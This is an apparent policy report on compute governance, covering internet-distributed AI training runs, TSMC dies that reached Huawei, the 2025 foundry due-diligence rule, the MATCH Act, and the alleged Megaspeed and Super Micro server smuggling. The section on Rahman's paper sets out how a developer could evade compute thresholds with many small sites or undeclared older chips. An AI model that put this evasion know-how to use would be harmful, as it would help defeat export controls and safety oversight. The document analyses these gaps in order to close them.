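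### What the runs have achieved

The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 on up to 112 H100s, in groups of eight, with participants it had approved. The model did not perform very well. It scored 32.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, while Meta's smaller Llama 2 from 2023, trained on twice as much text, scored 41.7%.

In 2025, INTELLECT-2 used reinforcement learning to further train an existing model, QwQ-32B. In this method, a model generates many attempts at a problem, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. Generating attempts is easy to spread across many computers because none has to wait for the others. More than 800 machines took part, and those generating attempts used four times as much computing power as those updating the model. Prime Intellect ran its next, larger project, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

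*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger run, which anyone could join without approval. A blockchain system rewarded participants whose updates improved the model. But each participant needed at least eight B200s, a recent Nvidia accelerator, and eight of them rent for about $50 an hour. The participants' chips spent about 94.5% of the time computing. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6% of Llama 2's largest version, but did somewhat worse on several other tests. The newsletter issue *ImportAI 449* (2026) compares the result to a standard model from 2023 or 2024.

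Only Pluralis-8B, described in *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), was trained mainly on consumer cards. The run began in May 2026 and lasted 40 days, using 330 contributed machines in total and about 60 at a time. RTX 4090s and 5090s made up 55% of the machines. Training continued even though owners joined 669 times and left 607 times. For each unit of peak computing power, the network processed 63% as much text as a cluster of H100s.

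This network was still quite different from one made up of home gaming PCs. The contributed machines had a median of 504 gigabytes of system memory, whereas a gaming PC usually has 16 to 64, so many of them were probably servers or expensive workstations. Pluralis also ran 44 machines of its own in a data centre. Of these, 24 handled the first and last layers and supplied 30% of the network's computing power. If the other 20 had the same chips, Pluralis supplied more than half.

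The largest model in these runs had 100 billion parameters. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, reports that the company Macrocosmos trained it on 48 A100s spread over five American data centres, at about 65% of the speed of a normal cluster. Macrocosmos stopped after two days to save money, when the model had trained on about a thousandth as much text as Covenant-72B. The run showed that the system works at this size, but it did not produce a useful model.

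| Run | Parameters | Training text, in tokens (word fragments) | Hardware at one time | Operations | How many times smaller than 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10^22 | 1,700 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | about 135 B200s | 4.8 × 10^23 | 210 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | about 60 contributed cards and 44 company machines | 3.1 × 10^22 | 3,200 |
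| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 A100s | about 7 × 10^20 | 150,000 |

### How many gaming cards a large run would take

The last column uses 10^26 operations because California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies to developers who train models with more than that. An RTX 4090 performs about 165 trillion 16-bit operations per second at the precision training normally needs. (The figure of 661 trillion that export rules use is for 8-bit numbers.) Suppose that each card achieves 30% of its peak speed and runs for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

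165 trillion × 0.30 × 8.64 million ≈ 4.3 × 10^20 operations per card

10^26 ÷ (4.3 × 10^20) ≈ 230,000 cards

That is about half a percent of the graphics cards sold in 2025. At the RTX 4090's launch price of $1,599, they would cost about $370 million, compared with about $975 million for the 39,000 H100s that could do the same arithmetic. Together they would draw about 100 megawatts, but no single house would use enough power to attract attention.

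This estimate leaves out all communication losses. The Pluralis network achieved about 24% of its peak speed, and at that efficiency the number rises to 290,000 cards. If owners lent their cards for only eight hours a day, it would be 870,000.

Drift between copies of the model also increases the computing needed. A model with 180 billion parameters would need about 120 RTX 4090s to hold each copy, so 290,000 cards would hold about 2,400 copies. By Epoch AI's extrapolation, training with that many copies would take over four times as much computing for the same result. Making up the difference with extra cards would bring the total to well over a million, even if they ran day and night. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B each averaged only about 16 or 17 copies, so nobody knows whether the extrapolation holds.

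Recruiting the owners may be harder still. Pluralis-8B received join requests from 612 internet addresses. The largest volunteer computing project has been Folding@home, which simulates proteins. At its peak speed, it would have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, a fifth of the target. A network that paid well could grow much larger, as Bitcoin has. Epoch AI estimates that Bitcoin uses some $30 billion of equipment. But most Bitcoin mining now happens at industrial sites, which a government can find much as it finds data centres.

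Epoch AI concludes that training over the internet is probably feasible at frontier scale but unlikely to reach it this decade. The computing power used in such runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both trends continued, internet-based runs would catch up in five and a half years. Growth may already have slowed, since Covenant-72B used less than twice as much computing power as Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter run from 2025.

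### The case that distributed training undermines governance

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, considers a better-funded developer who buys accelerators and spreads them over many small sites. The paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tests this scenario against the strictest proposal Rahman found, a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues. The treaty would ban training above 10^24 operations and require registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Rahman assumes that every site stays below the registration threshold, has an ordinary 100-megabit connection and can run for about two years.

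A simulation based on published experiments gives these minimum costs:

| Training operations | Where the threshold comes from | Hardware | Cost | Centralised run of equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | the draft treaty | 32 accelerators at 2 sites | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | the EU's AI Act | 544 accelerators at 34 sites | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | about 75,000 accelerators at 4,706 sites | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

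The argument is strong at the lower thresholds, because two rooms of 16 H100s would be very hard to find from their electricity use and many companies could afford them. It is much weaker at 10^26, where the developer would pay for a huge run and get a model about as good as a centralised run could produce with a fifth of the computing. The developer would also have to buy 75,000 accelerators without the sellers, lenders or tax authorities noticing, and hire people to maintain thousands of sites.

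Rahman's two-year limit assumes that the treaty has slowed AI progress. Rahman puts the equivalent limit today at about four and a half months, because a developer who takes longer will be overtaken by others with newer hardware and methods. Completing the same number of operations in that time would require more than five times as many chips. The simulation also relies on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, as Rahman acknowledges, so its figures for thousands of sites are rough.

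Rahman recommends registers of chips because distributed training wastes computing power, so a developer who distributes training has to obtain more chips without a record. But a register works well only if it covers most existing chips. Location checks and licensing features generally cannot be added to chips already sold unless they have suitable firmware, so many older accelerators will remain outside such systems for as long as they work.

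Mixed hardware makes this gap more serious. A developer could declare a set of new, registered chips and secretly add older ones to the same run, taking it over a legal limit. Google DeepMind (2026) says that its latest version of DiLoCo can already combine two generations of its TPU chips in one training run. The developer would still have to obtain the older chips, though, and a few hundred of them matter much more for a limit of 10^24 operations than for one of 10^26.

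Registration limits based on memory would help too. Rahman proposes requiring clusters to register if they have more high-bandwidth memory than 16 H100s, and estimates that this would make an undeclared run of 10^25 operations about 50% more expensive. Gaming cards use a different type of memory, so the rule would not cover them. The treaty's limit on computing power would still cover a room of about 50 RTX 4090s, but a home with one or two would be far below it.

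The simulation includes no gaming cards, and adding them would probably make a secret run harder. The developer would need about six times as many chips as with H100s, and would have to split each copy of the model among far more of them. A run that depended on a hundred thousand strangers would be unlikely to stay secret, and rewards for whistleblowers, which Rahman also recommends, would become more effective as the number of participants grew.

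An open network also has an organiser. In Pluralis-8B, a central service checked each machine's identity, assigned it part of the model and could shut it out by refusing to renew its credentials. A government could require the organiser of a large run to report it, as it might require a data-centre operator to report a large customer. This would cover companies such as Pluralis and Covenant AI, which already publish their runs, but would do little about a group that secretly organised a run from abroad.

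### Running models, and small dangerous ones

Consumer cards are much more useful for running finished models than for training them. Running a model requires only enough memory for its parameters and some working data, and companies often compress each parameter to 4 bits (half a byte). A 32-billion-parameter model such as QwQ-32B then takes about 16 gigabytes and fits on one RTX 4090. Covenant-72B, which took about 135 B200s to train, needs 36 gigabytes. Its developers have published the parameters, so anyone with two RTX 4090s, or one of the rebuilt 48-gigabyte cards, can run it.

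Slow connections also matter less for running a model. Two cards that each hold a copy can answer two users without exchanging data, so a thousand scattered cards can serve about a thousand times as many people as one. Even a model with a trillion parameters would need only about 500 gigabytes, or 21 RTX 4090s, though these would work best in the same room. Reinforcement learning gets some of the same advantage because most of its work is running the model. As developers use more of it, scattered hardware could contribute to a larger part of training.

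Some models could also be dangerous without being large. The US executive order on AI in force from October 2023 to January 2025 set its general reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, but at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. On the same assumptions as before, about 230 RTX 4090s could perform 10^23 operations in 100 days. The Pluralis-8B network performed almost a third of that number in 40 days. Adapting an existing model can take far less computation than training one.

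A government could not enforce a threshold that low by monitoring large data centres, and registering gaming cards would be as impractical here as it is for export controls. A government would have a better chance of success if it focused on developers before they publish a capable model, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. For biological models, it could also regulate companies that sell synthetic DNA, because their customers need the physical DNA as well as a computer.

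## Foundries: the Huawei dies made at TSMC and the 2025 due diligence rule

A government that regulates foundries deals with very few companies and can act before a chip exists. The United States tried this in 2020, when it began requiring foreign factories to get a licence if they used American technology to make chips for Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. TSMC stopped all shipments to Huawei on 15 September that year. Four years later, dies from TSMC turned up inside Huawei's main AI accelerator.

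### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to find out how they were built, made the discovery. It analysed the package and die of Huawei's Ascend 910B in 2024 (TechInsights, 2025). According to TweakTown's *Huawei Ascend 910B AI chip has secret TSMC chip inside*, the die came from TSMC, which learned of the finding that October and notified the governments in Taipei and Washington.

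TSMC matched the die to a design it was manufacturing for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency mining machines. TSMC then suspended shipments to Sophgo. Clarke notes in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* that Sophgo was not on the US list of restricted companies at the time. Sophgo denied ever having had a direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei, and it submitted a detailed investigation report in its defence, according to heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*. But two unnamed people told Reuters that Huawei had given its chip designs to Sophgo, which passed them on to TSMC, according to TechSpot.

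CSIS, a Washington think tank, estimated that Huawei obtained as many as two million dies this way, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, put the number at nearly three million. Huawei's next accelerator, the Ascend 910C, joins two of these dies in one package and performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 79% as many as an H100. Two million dies would make a million 910Cs, though the real total was probably smaller because some dies are always lost in packaging. A million 910Cs would have the same theoretical arithmetic speed as 790,000 H100s, which is more than the number of H100s and H200s that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold in the last quarter of 2024.

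It is harder to establish how much TSMC could have known. TSMC knew the die size and how many wafers Sophgo ordered, so its engineers could see that this was not a phone chip. It had also made the original Ascend 910 for Huawei before the 2020 cut-off, so it had an earlier Huawei design to compare it with.

But a foundry may not be allowed to make that comparison. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) notes that contracts can prohibit foundries from analysing a customer's design file. Even with permission, a foundry would find it difficult to work out a chip's performance from the file, which describes billions of shapes to print on silicon. Performance also depends on the clock speed the designer later chooses and which parts of the chip are switched on. If somebody in China joined the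 die to its memory, TSMC would have seen only the bare die.

US guidance didn't help much either. Since October 2023, BIS had told foundries to investigate an order if the product would contain more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. Below 50 billion transistors, a foundry had little information beyond what the customer told it, although BIS later concluded that such chips could also exceed the export limits.

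In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more to settle the US investigation. The law allows fines of up to twice the value of the transactions, which implies that the orders were worth at least $500 million, or about $250 for each of two million dies. TSMC's revenue in 2024 was about $90 billion, so it had little to gain from knowingly taking the risk and little commercial reason to look closely at one mid-sized customer. In *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation*, Cao (2025) noted that it was unclear how or when the matter would end. Neither side appears to have announced a settlement since.

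In January 2025 the US government placed 16 companies, including Sophgo, on the Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence before selling controlled goods to listed companies. JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* cites the risk of diversion to Huawei as one of the official reasons. The listing stops Sophgo, but Huawei could try again through a company that isn't listed yet.

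### The foundry rule, step by step

BIS issued its foundry due diligence rule on the same day as the listings, and companies had to comply from 31 January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025), the press release for both measures, presents the rule as a way to prevent diversion to China. Under the rule, a foundry must now assume that an advanced chip needs a licence until a sufficiently credible party shows otherwise.

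The assumption applies to any logic chip, meaning one that processes data rather than storing it, that is made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a newer one, or that has transistors that rise above the silicon surface instead of lying flat. This covers the main processors in modern phones and laptops, gaming GPUs and AI accelerators. The foundry or packager must presume that each chip belongs in the same export category as the H100 and that its designer made or marketed it for data centres.

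There were originally three ways to overcome the presumption:

1. The designer is on a list of companies that the US government has approved, or it qualifies as an "authorised" designer.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the transistor count is below a set limit.
3. An approved packaging company does the packaging and gives the same attestation.

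The first list of approved designers had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet and Boeing. Other companies could count as authorised if they had their headquarters in Taiwan or in one of a group of countries that cooperate with the US on export controls. They also could not have a parent company in China, and had to agree to provide information about themselves for the foundry to send to BIS. The 24 approved packagers included ASE, Amkor, Samsung and TSMC.

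For the attestations, BIS chose measurements that a factory can check without understanding the design. The transistor count is an approximation:

approximated transistor count = transistors that fit in a square millimetre × die area in square millimetres

The density is a property of the manufacturing process. TSMC's 5-nanometre generation fits roughly 140 million transistors in a square millimetre, so a die of about 214 square millimetres counts as having 30 billion. By the same method, an H100, at 814 square millimetres, counts as having about 114 billion. Nvidia's figure for the actual count is 80 billion, which is lower because designers do not pack the whole die as densely as the process permits. The foundry can do this calculation without access to the design file, which avoids the problem with contracts.

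The count covers everything in the finished package. BIS had worried that a customer could order a die just below the limit and have another company combine several of them. Two dies of 20 billion transistors each now count as 40 billion if they end up side by side. The limits rise over time, but only for chips without high-bandwidth memory (HBM):

| Year of shipment | With HBM | Without HBM |
|---|---|---|
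| 2025 and 2026 | below 30 billion | below 30 billion |
| 2027 | below 30 billion | below 35 billion |
| 2029 onwards | below 30 billion | below 40 billion |

The explanation BIS published with the rule gives no separate figure for 2028. The increases allow phone and laptop chips to grow, while a chip with HBM, which is probably for AI, remains subject to the original limit.

This rule would probably have stopped the Sophgo orders. Sophgo is Chinese, so it could not have become an approved or authorised designer. If the packaging took place in China, TSMC could not have vouched for the transistor count. It would have had to apply for a licence and explain to BIS what the chip was.

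BIS considers it "very unlikely" that a chip below the transistor limit is an advanced AI chip, but there is at least one exception. The first AI chip from the American company Groq is a 14-nanometre design with about 27 billion transistors and no HBM. Its published speed of 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second gives it a TPP of 6,000, above the main export limit of 4,800. Such a chip would still need a licence for China, but a truthful transistor count would remove the presumption, and the foundry would again depend on what the designer told it about performance.

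### What foundries must report

Every quarter, foundries report to BIS on the chips they make for authorised designers that are controlled or presumed to be controlled. They do not have to report on approved designers such as Nvidia, because the government has already vetted them. Each report gives the designer's name, address and contact person, and lists the products, any known model numbers and the quantities sold. It is due a month after the quarter ends, so the report for August to October 2026 was due on 30 November.

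The foundry must also send a completed questionnaire about the designer. The questions cover the company's legitimacy, whether it or anyone else in the deal appears on a US restricted list, whether a freight company is listed as the final destination, and whether anyone seems to be paying too much. If the foundry can't explain a "yes", it must investigate before going ahead.

BIS put this duty on foundries because only a few can make such chips, while far more designers and packagers work with them. In the Sophgo case, a report with quantities could have shown officials that a little-known company was ordering hundreds of thousands of large dies, and they could have asked which servers the dies were going into. However, BIS staff have to read the reports and follow them up, and they depend on the foundry to describe its customer accurately.

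### The rule in late 2026

The rule is still in force, with two important changes. Authorised status was due to become temporary after 13 April 2026, but in April the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December. After that, a designer that meets the conditions can count as authorised only for 180 days after it applies for approval. The agency expected the extension to bring 75 more requests and about 20 more approved designers.

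The other change came in November, in a rule that mainly concerns renting chips to Chinese companies. That rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), removed some of the ways to overcome the presumption for designers in countries that need a licence to receive advanced AI chips. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November, and whether it affects a designer depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based.

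이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, explains that an attested transistor count no longer overcomes the presumption for designers from countries of concern such as China and Russia, or from Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, whether the foundry or an approved packager gives the figure. These designers now need approved or authorised status to overcome it. The aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in South-East Asia and ordering AI chips from Korean or Taiwanese foundries in pieces small enough to pass the transistor count.

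Smaller designers without approved status had been the main users of the attestations, so Samsung's foundry and South Korea's packaging companies may lose some orders because of this change. Six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean. An honest chip start-up in Singapore also now has to satisfy the US government that it can be trusted before a foundry can make its chips without a licence, however small the chips are.

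The change seems to affect consumer chips too. In 2025 the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi introduced the XRING O1, a phone processor with 19 billion transistors that TSMC makes on a 3-nanometre process. Under the original rule, TSMC or an approved packager could attest that such a chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Neither can do so now for Xiaomi, because its headquarters are in China. Xiaomi also cannot become an approved designer, because Chinese companies are not eligible. Unless BIS makes an exception, TSMC would apparently need a licence to ship the XRING O1, although nobody would use a phone chip to train a large AI model.

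Members of Congress from both parties have complained about enforcement. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute to Require the Trump Administration to Turn* (2026) announced that Senator Elizabeth Warren had formally demanded information on what she called a failure to enforce the chip controls against China. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reported that in August the Republican John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wanted the government to enforce the Biden-era requirement that chipmakers check their customers. A billion-dollar penalty for TSMC would have shown other foundries that weak checks are expensive, but without one it is hard to tell how seriously they take the rule.

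### Gaming and data-centre chips at the same factory

The transistor limits can separate a phone processor from a large AI chip, but not a gaming card from an accelerator. TSMC makes all the Nvidia chips below on closely related versions of its 5-nanometre process.

| Product | Main market | Transistors | Die area | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | data centres | 80 billion | 814 mm² | HBM, inside the package |
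| RTX 4090 | gamers | 76 billion | 609 mm² | graphics memory, on the circuit board |
| L40S | data centres | 76 billion | 609 mm² | graphics memory, on the circuit board |
| RTX 5090 | gamers | 92 billion | 750 mm² | graphics memory, on the circuit board |
| RTX 4070 | gamers | 36 billion | 295 mm² | graphics memory, on the circuit board |
| L4 | data centres | 36 billion | 295 mm² | graphics memory, on the circuit board |

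The RTX 5090 has more transistors than the H100, and all six chips exceed the 30 billion transistor limit. A lower limit would cover more ordinary chips, while a higher one would exempt the L4, a small server accelerator. The L4 has a TPP of about 1,940 and a performance density of about 6.6, which is enough to require a licence for China under the October 2023 test for data-centre chips.

The RTX 4090 and the L40S use the same die, as do the RTX 4070 and the L4. Nvidia can decide after manufacturing which product a die will become, so TSMC cannot tell by examining the silicon. The RTX 4090D for China comes off the same production line as the RTX 4090, although the export rules treat them differently.

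Packaging gives a better clue. HBM has to sit right beside the die, usually on a thin layer of silicon that carries thousands of connections between them. A gaming card's memory goes on the circuit board instead, so a packager that mounts five stacks of HBM next to an 814-square-millimetre die can be fairly sure it isn't making a gaming card. The original Ascend 910 had a similar layout, with a compute die, a second die for moving data in and out, and four stacks of HBM.

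The L40S and L4 have no HBM, and neither do the gaming cards that Chinese companies have been putting in servers. A rule based on HBM usefully covers the accelerators best suited to training large models, but it misses many chips that can run trained models. The packager knows little more about those chips than the foundry does.

BIS avoided this problem by trusting the designer. Nvidia is on the approved list, so TSMC can accept its account of which chips are for gamers and which are for data centres. Under the rule, the foundry therefore mostly checks who is ordering and relies on the designer to distinguish consumer chips from data-centre chips.

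### The foundry as a point of control

The case for putting duties on foundries is still good, because a customer that TSMC turns away has few alternatives. Advanced chips also take months to manufacture, so the foundry can stop an order while it still has the dies.

A foundry loses that control once it ships the dies. In 2024 TSMC could suspend deliveries to Sophgo but could not recover the dies it had already delivered. It learned where they were only because TechInsights had obtained an Ascend processor and opened it. Samples of the newer 910C that TechInsights examined in 2025 also contained TSMC dies. Taking chips apart is a good way to establish who made them, but by the time someone does so, the buyer may have enough for several years.

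A foundry also can't tell how the chips from a genuine order will be used. Most of the accelerators that resellers have smuggled into China are genuine Nvidia products, so no foundry check would have caught them.

American control over TSMC depends partly on Taiwan's government. The US can fine the company and threaten its access to American tools, but US inspectors need Taiwanese help to visit a factory in Hsinchu or question its staff. Taiwan has its own reasons to help. It has long restricted the transfer of advanced chipmaking to China, and in June 2025 it began requiring permits for exports to Huawei and the Chinese foundry SMIC. But its relations with Washington have sometimes been strained. The report of a possible billion-dollar fine came days after President Trump announced a 32% tariff on imports from Taiwan. If Taiwan's government feels badly treated, it could still obey US rules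 but be slower to volunteer information.

### Chinese foundries and the MATCH Act

These checks do not reach SMIC, China's most advanced foundry, which has no reason to report its Chinese customers to Washington. In 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone whose processor SMIC had made on a 7-nanometre process, according to PhoneArena. This surprised many people in Washington because SMIC had no extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. It used an older type of lithography, which needs more steps for the finest patterns and tends to produce more faulty chips.

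SMIC also makes Ascend dies. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Two million TSMC dies would be enough for one million 910Cs, five times that number, so the Sophgo orders may have equalled several years of Chinese production at that rate. Huawei reportedly planned to make around 600,000 910Cs in 2026. If Chinese output keeps growing, a strict rule for TSMC will have less effect on how much computing power China has, and will mainly determine which foundry gets the business.

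The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would apply one step earlier, to the machines that foundries buy. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), an article published in July, says the bill aims to slow China's chip industry by pushing American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to the country. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved a version, and senators planned to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. An amendment on chipmaking technology, published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, gives the strategic argument that the US and its allies have an advantage in the equipment and software behind advanced chips and should protect it.

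Allies matter because American companies do not make everything a foundry needs. ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan sell equipment that Chinese factories cannot easily replace. The best argument for the bill is that if only the US restricts its companies, Chinese foundries can buy some of the same kinds of machine from Japan or Europe, and American firms lose sales for little benefit. There are also few equipment suppliers, and a lithography machine is far harder to smuggle than chips.

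The bill faces significant opposition from the technology industry, according to the same article. Equipment makers could lose a lot of revenue. China accounted for about a third of ASML's machine sales in 2025, and that income helps pay for developing the next generation of machines. The Dutch and Japanese governments would have to restrict some of their countries' most successful exporters to carry out a policy made in Washington. Wider restrictions would also give Chinese foundries more reason to buy from Chinese toolmakers, whose machines are not yet as good but would improve with more customers.

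The Chinese government also objects. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, quotes the embassy's spokesman, Liu Chang, warning of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains. Chow also notes that the bill advanced while the Trump administration was loosening other restrictions, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell H200s to China. Allies could reasonably ask why their companies should stop selling machines to Chinese factories while an American company sells finished accelerators to Chinese customers.

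A limit on equipment is even less selective than a limit at the foundry. The same 7-nanometre production line can make accelerators, phone processors and gaming chips, and the equipment supplier does not control which of these the line makes. A new law would also not remove the machines already in China, although a ban on spare parts and repairs would make them harder to keep running.

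## Megaspeed and the smuggled servers: losing track of chips after sale

Until November 2026, a buyer in Singapore or Malaysia could generally import Nvidia's best accelerators without a US export licence, unless the buyer or its parent company was based in China or another restricted country. The seller had to vet the customer before shipping, but nobody was routinely required to check afterwards that the servers were where the customer had said they would be. US prosecutors allege that smugglers sent billions of dollars' worth of servers to China, some of them on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud.

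### What Megaspeed ordered

Reuters reviewed internal Megaspeed records with 110 entries from 2024 and 2025, totalling $13.3 billion. According to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), that total overstates the company's business because it includes deposits, loans and overlapping transactions.

Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, placed the largest of the company's hardware orders with Aivres Systems, a California company with ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the US Entity List.

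| Product | Units ordered | Price | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 servers, two orders | 3,450 | $843 million | 27,600 |
| H200 servers, two orders | 3,066 | $746 million | about 24,500 |
| GB300 systems, one order | 249 | $804 million | about 17,900 |

The last column assumes eight chips per server and 72 per GB300 system, since the GB300 systems' price of $3.2 million each suggests they are full racks. The orders total about 70,000 accelerators, which would need roughly 100 megawatts.

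The records also show where Megaspeed planned to put its equipment. In May 2025 it recorded a seven-year, $897 million agreement for 96 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia, and in August a proposed deal for another 100 megawatts there. Other entries cover a project in Indonesia and 85 racks for a data centre in Bangkok. According to the records, Megaspeed had arranged enough space and power for these orders.

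Megaspeed's main customer was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by Alibaba. One $445 million agreement covers 2,248 computing modules. Speedmatrix ordered the same number of H200 servers from Aivres, so Megaspeed may have bought those machines for Alibaba to rent. Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad legally at the time, and Alibaba says Apex never broke US export rules.

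Megaspeed's Singapore entity also signed a smaller order that is harder to explain, a $42 million supplement for 166 units of the H800, the version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia designed for China. A data centre in South-East Asia would have had little reason to choose the H800 over the H100. Sellers had H800s left over after the October 2023 rule restricted their export to China, but Megaspeed's order was priced at about $253,000 a unit, slightly more than Speedmatrix's H100 servers.

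Reuters could not establish which orders suppliers fulfilled, who used all the equipment or whether anyone obtained the necessary licences. The Ukrainian site InternetUA similarly notes in *Чипи Nvidia на $13,3 млрд для клієнтів із Китаю* (2026) that the documents do not prove that any hardware physically reached China.

### What officials allege about Megaspeed

The US Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity. The *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) describes what followed. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected Megaspeed in person with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

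Speedmatrix ordered the GB300 systems in July 2025, the month after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Aivres may never have delivered them, but the order shows how little a chip designer can do alone. A designer's "no sell" list only works if server makers also apply it to listed customers and their subsidiaries.

In November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Apex and four other companies to the Entity List because of a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. The rule doesn't say that any diversion took place, as the blog Bot Mutiny pointed out in *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

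Prosecutors went further in a new indictment on 8 December. They allege that Megaspeed presents itself as a lawful cloud company but also helps divert Nvidia's chips to Chinese buyers, according to Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026). They accuse Shuwei Shao, a Chinese businessman, of financing server purchases for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinating shipments to China. They have not charged Megaspeed itself, which says it conducts "legitimate and lawful business" and has procedures for complying with US export rules.

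Jensen Huang told Congress in early December that Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips. The same week, Nvidia said it would delay its quarterly report while it examined possible export violations, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Singapore police investigated suspected false declarations about server purchases and found insufficient evidence against Megaspeed's former chief executive. They are still investigating the company and six other people, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

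No court has yet found that Megaspeed diverted any chips. If the prosecutors are right, the servers were diverted between the manufacturer and the data centre where they were supposed to run. The data centre's landlord was well placed to notice, because it is easy to see when a customer leases space for thousands of servers and installs far fewer. But a landlord who still receives the rent has no particular reason to tell anyone. As far as the public record shows, the Commerce Department's monitoring uncovered the case, rather than a report from a seller or landlord.

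### The $2.5 billion server case

The December indictment expanded a case that prosecutors brought in March 2026 over servers from Super Micro, a California manufacturer. They allege a conspiracy to divert to China more than $2.5 billion worth of the company's servers containing Nvidia chips. The defendants include Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, and a former sales manager. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the sales manager and Shao are fugitives. A fourth man, a broker who had worked for Super Micro as a contractor, pleaded guilty in October.

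The US Department of Justice says in *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) that the group acted partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. According to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), one of Shao's companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems.

Prosecutors give the value of the servers, but the number of chips is easy to estimate roughly. Megaspeed's H100 and H200 servers cost about $244,000 each:

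$2.5 billion ÷ $244,000 ≈ 10,000 servers, or about 82,000 chips

The true number could be much lower, because servers with newer chips cost more.

In this case, Super Micro lost track of the servers after selling them to a buyer who, prosecutors say, gave false information about where they were going. According to the indictment, members of its compliance team raised concerns about the purchases, and Liaw pressed them to "speed up their compliance review". Inspections after the sale did not help, because the defendants allegedly deceived the inspectors when the real servers were already in China.

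Super Micro blames "three rogue individuals" for subverting its checks, and prosecutors have not charged the company. Super Micro says it blocked Megaspeed as a customer in February 2025, four months before Nvidia did. But the indictment quotes a message from July 2025 in which Liaw urges Shao to order 256 servers quickly. If the allegations are true, blocking Megaspeed by name did not end the scheme. A federal investigation exposed it, and part of the evidence comes from the defendants' messages.

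Inspectors can more easily confirm that a room contains servers than that each one is the machine the manufacturer sold. This is one reason for interest in chips that can help prove their own location.

By mid-November 2026 US prosecutors had charged 17 people in six semiconductor smuggling investigations since the start of President Trump's second term. Two of the earlier cases involved chips that left from the United States. In August 2025 prosecutors charged two people with illegally exporting chips, including H100s, through Singapore and Malaysia, according to TechCentral.ie's *Two accused of illegally exporting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2025). That November they charged four men over chips that allegedly travelled from Alabama through Malaysia and Thailand (Fortune, 2025). By the time these chips left the country, the sellers had already lost track of them, but American customs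 officers and freight companies could still have noticed them, which they cannot do when chips go straight from an Asian factory to an Asian buyer.

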